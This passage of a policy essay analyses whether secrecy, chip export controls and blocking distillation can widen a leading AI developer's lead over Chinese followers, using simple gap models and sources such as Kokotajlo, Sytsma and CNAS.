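The effect of one channel, espionage, can be measured more cleanly. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) studied information that East German informants sent home from the West between 1970 and 1989. They estimate that without this information, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower by the end of the Cold War. If the East had been half as productive as the West, it would have been 43 percent as productive without the spying. A few high-quality pieces of information produced most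 of the benefit, and sectors closer to the West German frontier gained more. An effect of this size should worry a leader with close rivals, but espionage was not the main source of East Germany's productivity.

The main alternative to premise 1 is that compute matters more than leaks. Anson Ho of Epoch AI calls compute the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier. On this view, followers may lag by a steady interval even if every channel is closed. For example, if a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and both companies' compute grows fourfold a year, the follower will reach the leader's current level in 20 months and will stay 20 months behind in compute as long as those growth rates hold.

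Chinese models have trailed by about seven months, so greater efficiency would have to make up the other thirteen months. Some of that efficiency presumably comes from borrowed ideas, but the calculation can't separate those from the followers' own. It is also rough, because Ho's tenfold figure compares Anthropic with two of the smaller Chinese developers.

Like Ho, Anthropic considers compute the most important input. But Anthropic thinks Chinese developers have largely made up for their shortage of compute through distillation and by getting around chip controls, while Ho doubts that distillation could help that much.

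### Closing enough channels at once

CNAS groups Chinese developers' responses to chip controls into getting more chips (by smuggling, renting or making them), industrial espionage, and distillation. Distillation partly replaces getting more chips, because a developer that has Claude write its training data is using American chips to do it.

Channels can replace one another because they often carry the same information. Suppose that within six months a follower has a 60 percent chance of learning a technique from a new recruit, a 50 percent chance of working it out from the leader's product, and a 40 percent chance of hearing about it through gossip. If these chances are independent, the follower has an 88 percent chance of learning the technique through at least one channel. A ban on recruiting lowers that to 70 percent. If the other two channels were already closed, the same ban would lower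 it from 60 percent to zero. A government that closes one channel and sees little effect may therefore conclude too soon that the channel was unimportant.

Some measures do reinforce each other. Anthropic argues that tighter chip controls would also hamper distillation, since a developer needs a minimum amount of compute to use the stronger model's answers. But fine-tuning needs little compute. By the $6ND$ rule, training a 32-billion-parameter student on one pass through R1's 4.3 billion tokens takes about $8 \times 10^{20}$ operations, roughly a five-thousandth of what R1 took to train. Chip controls would do much more to limit the pre-training and reinforcement learning that a competitive model also needs.

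The table applies some partial measures to the two invented followers.

| Measure | Dependent follower's gap after two years | Self-reliant follower's gap after two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 months | 5.0 months |
| Halve the flow of know-how | 8.5 | 6.1 |
| Stop all of it | 17.0 | 7.4 |
| Slow the follower's own research by a fifth, through chip controls | 5.9 | 8.4 |
| Stop all know-how and apply the chip controls | 19.4 | 11.7 |

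Halving the flow of know-how achieves much less than half of what stopping it would. A dependent follower falls further behind until it has more to borrow, and the gap settles again at ten months. If the flow stopped, the gap would keep growing. Chip controls have little effect on a dependent follower for the same reason, but against a self-reliant follower they have more effect than closing every know-how channel. The choice between chip controls and secrecy therefore depends on premise 1.

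Anthropic's range is possible under favourable assumptions. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would leave the United States with about eleven times as much compute as China's AI sector. Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, which would make $r$ about 0.3. A follower five months behind would then be nearly 22 months behind after two years if no know-how reached it. If half the usual know-how still reached it, it would be only nine months behind. But if a model's capability depends mainly on how much compute its developer has, as in the 20-month example, a follower whose compute grows as fast as the leader's can keep pace without outside know-how, and $r$ is close to 1.

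In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argues that AI companies can keep secrets better than whole countries could. He notes that England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. A company has far fewer people to watch than a country does. His argument is plausible for training methods, but less so for a product that the company sells to millions of people.

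Followers can also learn from each other. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has acquired an American model's abilities, the others can distil from that developer freely. Stopping most distillers may therefore achieve little if the best one still succeeds. Even with perfect secrecy, followers could make the same discoveries independently, which is part of $r$ in this model.

### What secrecy costs the leader

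Under Ho's condition, closing a channel widens the gap only if the follower loses more than the leader. Export controls on chips meet this condition fairly easily. American chipmakers lose sales, but American AI developers have at least as many chips as before. A leader that blocks distillation loses some honest customers and some engineers' time, but little of its own research.

Secrecy inside the leading company is more damaging to its research, because researchers who can't discuss their work may repeat each other's failed experiments or miss a solution that a colleague has already found. There is no good measurement of this effect in AI. The Manhattan Project provides some indirect evidence, since even its director, General Groves, accepted open discussion at Los Alamos.

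Even a small slowdown from secrecy could matter. Suppose secrecy closes every know-how channel but slows the leader by 10 percent. The dependent follower is still 14.6 months behind after two years, so the leader has gained a lot against it. But the leader gains nothing against the self-reliant follower, because both now make 0.9 months of progress per month and the gap stays at five months. If secrecy slows the leader by 20 percent, the self-reliant follower is only 2.6 months behind after two years. Gan proves more generally that a leader that advances more slowly than the follower can through its own research will eventually lose its lead, unless it reaches the end of the contest first.

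Withholding products has a different cost. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study, models two competing economies in which wide use of AI helps to improve it and better AI leads to wider use. When computing hardware is plentiful, a lead can feed on itself if

$$\beta\rho > \lambda_x\lambda_z$$

where $\beta$ is how strongly use improves the technology, $\rho$ is how strongly better technology increases use, and $\lambda_x$ and $\lambda_z$ are the rates at which leads in technology and in use would fade by themselves. Suppose both would fade at a rate of 0.2 a year, so the right-hand side is 0.04. With $\beta$ and $\rho$ at 0.3, the left-hand side is 0.09 and the lead grows. If the leader keeps its best models from customers and $\rho$ drops to 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.03 and the lead fades. These numbers are invented, and Sytsma had no historical data for $\beta$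 or $\rho$ either. But the model shows how a company could protect its lead from distillers and still lose it.

In 2019, Kokotajlo thought a leading project could run for about five years on money from investors, a parent company or a government without selling much, as DeepMind had. That is harder to imagine at Anthropic's current rate of spending on compute, unless a government paid.

A leader could also try to speed up instead of hiding its work from rivals. Lawfare published an argument that this often backfires in AI because when the leader speeds up, its competitors do too. That is half right for the dependent follower. If the leader's pace rises from 1 to 1.5, the follower's eventually rises to 1.5 as well, but the gap doubles to ten months of progress at the old pace.

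### What a lead of 6, 12 or 24 months would permit

The best American developers already lead China by roughly six months. A lead of that length is useful for defence. Anthropic reports that with access to Mythos Preview, the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A software maker that gets such a model six months before attackers do can fix many bugs in that time, though many of its users may not have installed the fixes by the end of it.

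A leader could also use a 12- or 24-month lead to slow down. With the know-how channels closed, a leader that stopped work would stay ahead for $g/r$ months. A 12-month lead would last 24 months against the dependent follower and about 13 against the self-reliant one. A 24-month lead would last twice as long in each case. The Institute for Progress (IFP) likewise proposes extending the American lead to give the United States more time. Anthropic says close competition also pushes companies to release models before testing them properly.

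The real pause would be shorter if the follower's compute kept growing. In Gan's main example, where channels stay open and both sides agree to pause, a follower that secretly broke the agreement at the start would need 12 months to catch up. It would need 8.6 months if it broke the agreement after one year and 5.7 months if it did so after two. Inspectors would therefore have less time to detect cheating as the pause went on, even though the capability gap hadn't changed.

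None of this amounts to prevailing over a rival that resists. Kokotajlo argues from military history that a lead could go that far. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and in Kokotajlo's view, a country 30 years ahead of the rest could have conquered the world at several points in the last 300 years. If AI makes progress 10 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, a three-year lead would be worth as much. At 100 times faster, the equivalent lead would be about four months. By this reasoning, even a six-month lead might be enough.

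Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in the argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. Keeping ideas secret can increase a lead measured in ideas without increasing it in months. A leader with 120 secret ideas is twelve months ahead of a rival that finds ten a month. If the rival starts finding 100 a month, the same 120 ideas put the leader just over five weeks ahead. To stay twelve months ahead, the leader would need 1,200. Kokotajlo concluded that a project producing only a small share of the world's new ideas would find it very hard to keep a lead of several years, but thought a company doing 30 percent of the important research at the start would probably still have enough for a decisive advantage.

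Even with the correction, a short lead can be dangerous. Suppose that in Nelson and Phelps's original model, the follower closes a tenth of the gap each month. If the frontier grows by 5 percent a month, the follower settles at two-thirds of the leader's level, about eight months behind. If the frontier grows by 50 percent a month, the follower settles at a sixth of the leader's level but is less than four months behind. With faster growth, the lead in time is less than half as long, but the leader's ability is six times the follower's instead of 1.5 times. Whether the lead in time or the difference in ability matters in a conflict depends on what the extra ability can do.

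*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that a lead in AI could be decisive. Military strength depends largely on having many weapons, such as drones, and slow progress in robotics may keep a leader from building them quickly. To gain a decisive advantage, a leader might need to be far enough ahead to undermine its rivals' nuclear deterrents. The United States wasn't confident of victory even when it alone had atomic weapons. Anthropic counters that a government can use some new abilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities, within weeks. That is true of cyberattacks, so the strongest case for a short lead being decisive is one in which software alone could disable an opponent's forces, but neither source shows that it could.

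To be decisive, a lead also has to last. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that AI leads erode too quickly to become permanent, and notes that the cost of running models fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Falling costs help the leader too, so they don't close the gap by themselves. But they soon make a given ability affordable to countries with far less compute, so a leader whose advantage rests on that ability has to use it early or replace it.

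In Sytsma's simulations, the leader starts 3, 6, 12 or 24 months ahead, and whether its lead lasts depends on the strength of the links between technology, use and investment rather than the length of the head start. If those links are strong enough, even a modest lead compounds into economic dominance; otherwise, rivals catch up. The study assumes that AI can replace all human labour, so it describes a later stage than today's. Automated AI research could change $r$ well before then. It could lower $r$ if the leader's better models and larger supply of chips speed up its research more than followers' research, or raise $r$ if followers' models can do much the same work.

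Sytsma found that a follower's countermeasures work much better while the economic gap is still small. A government that expected a rival's lead to become decisive would therefore have good reason to act early, by spending more on its own research, stealing what it could no longer buy, or threatening the leader before the gap opened.
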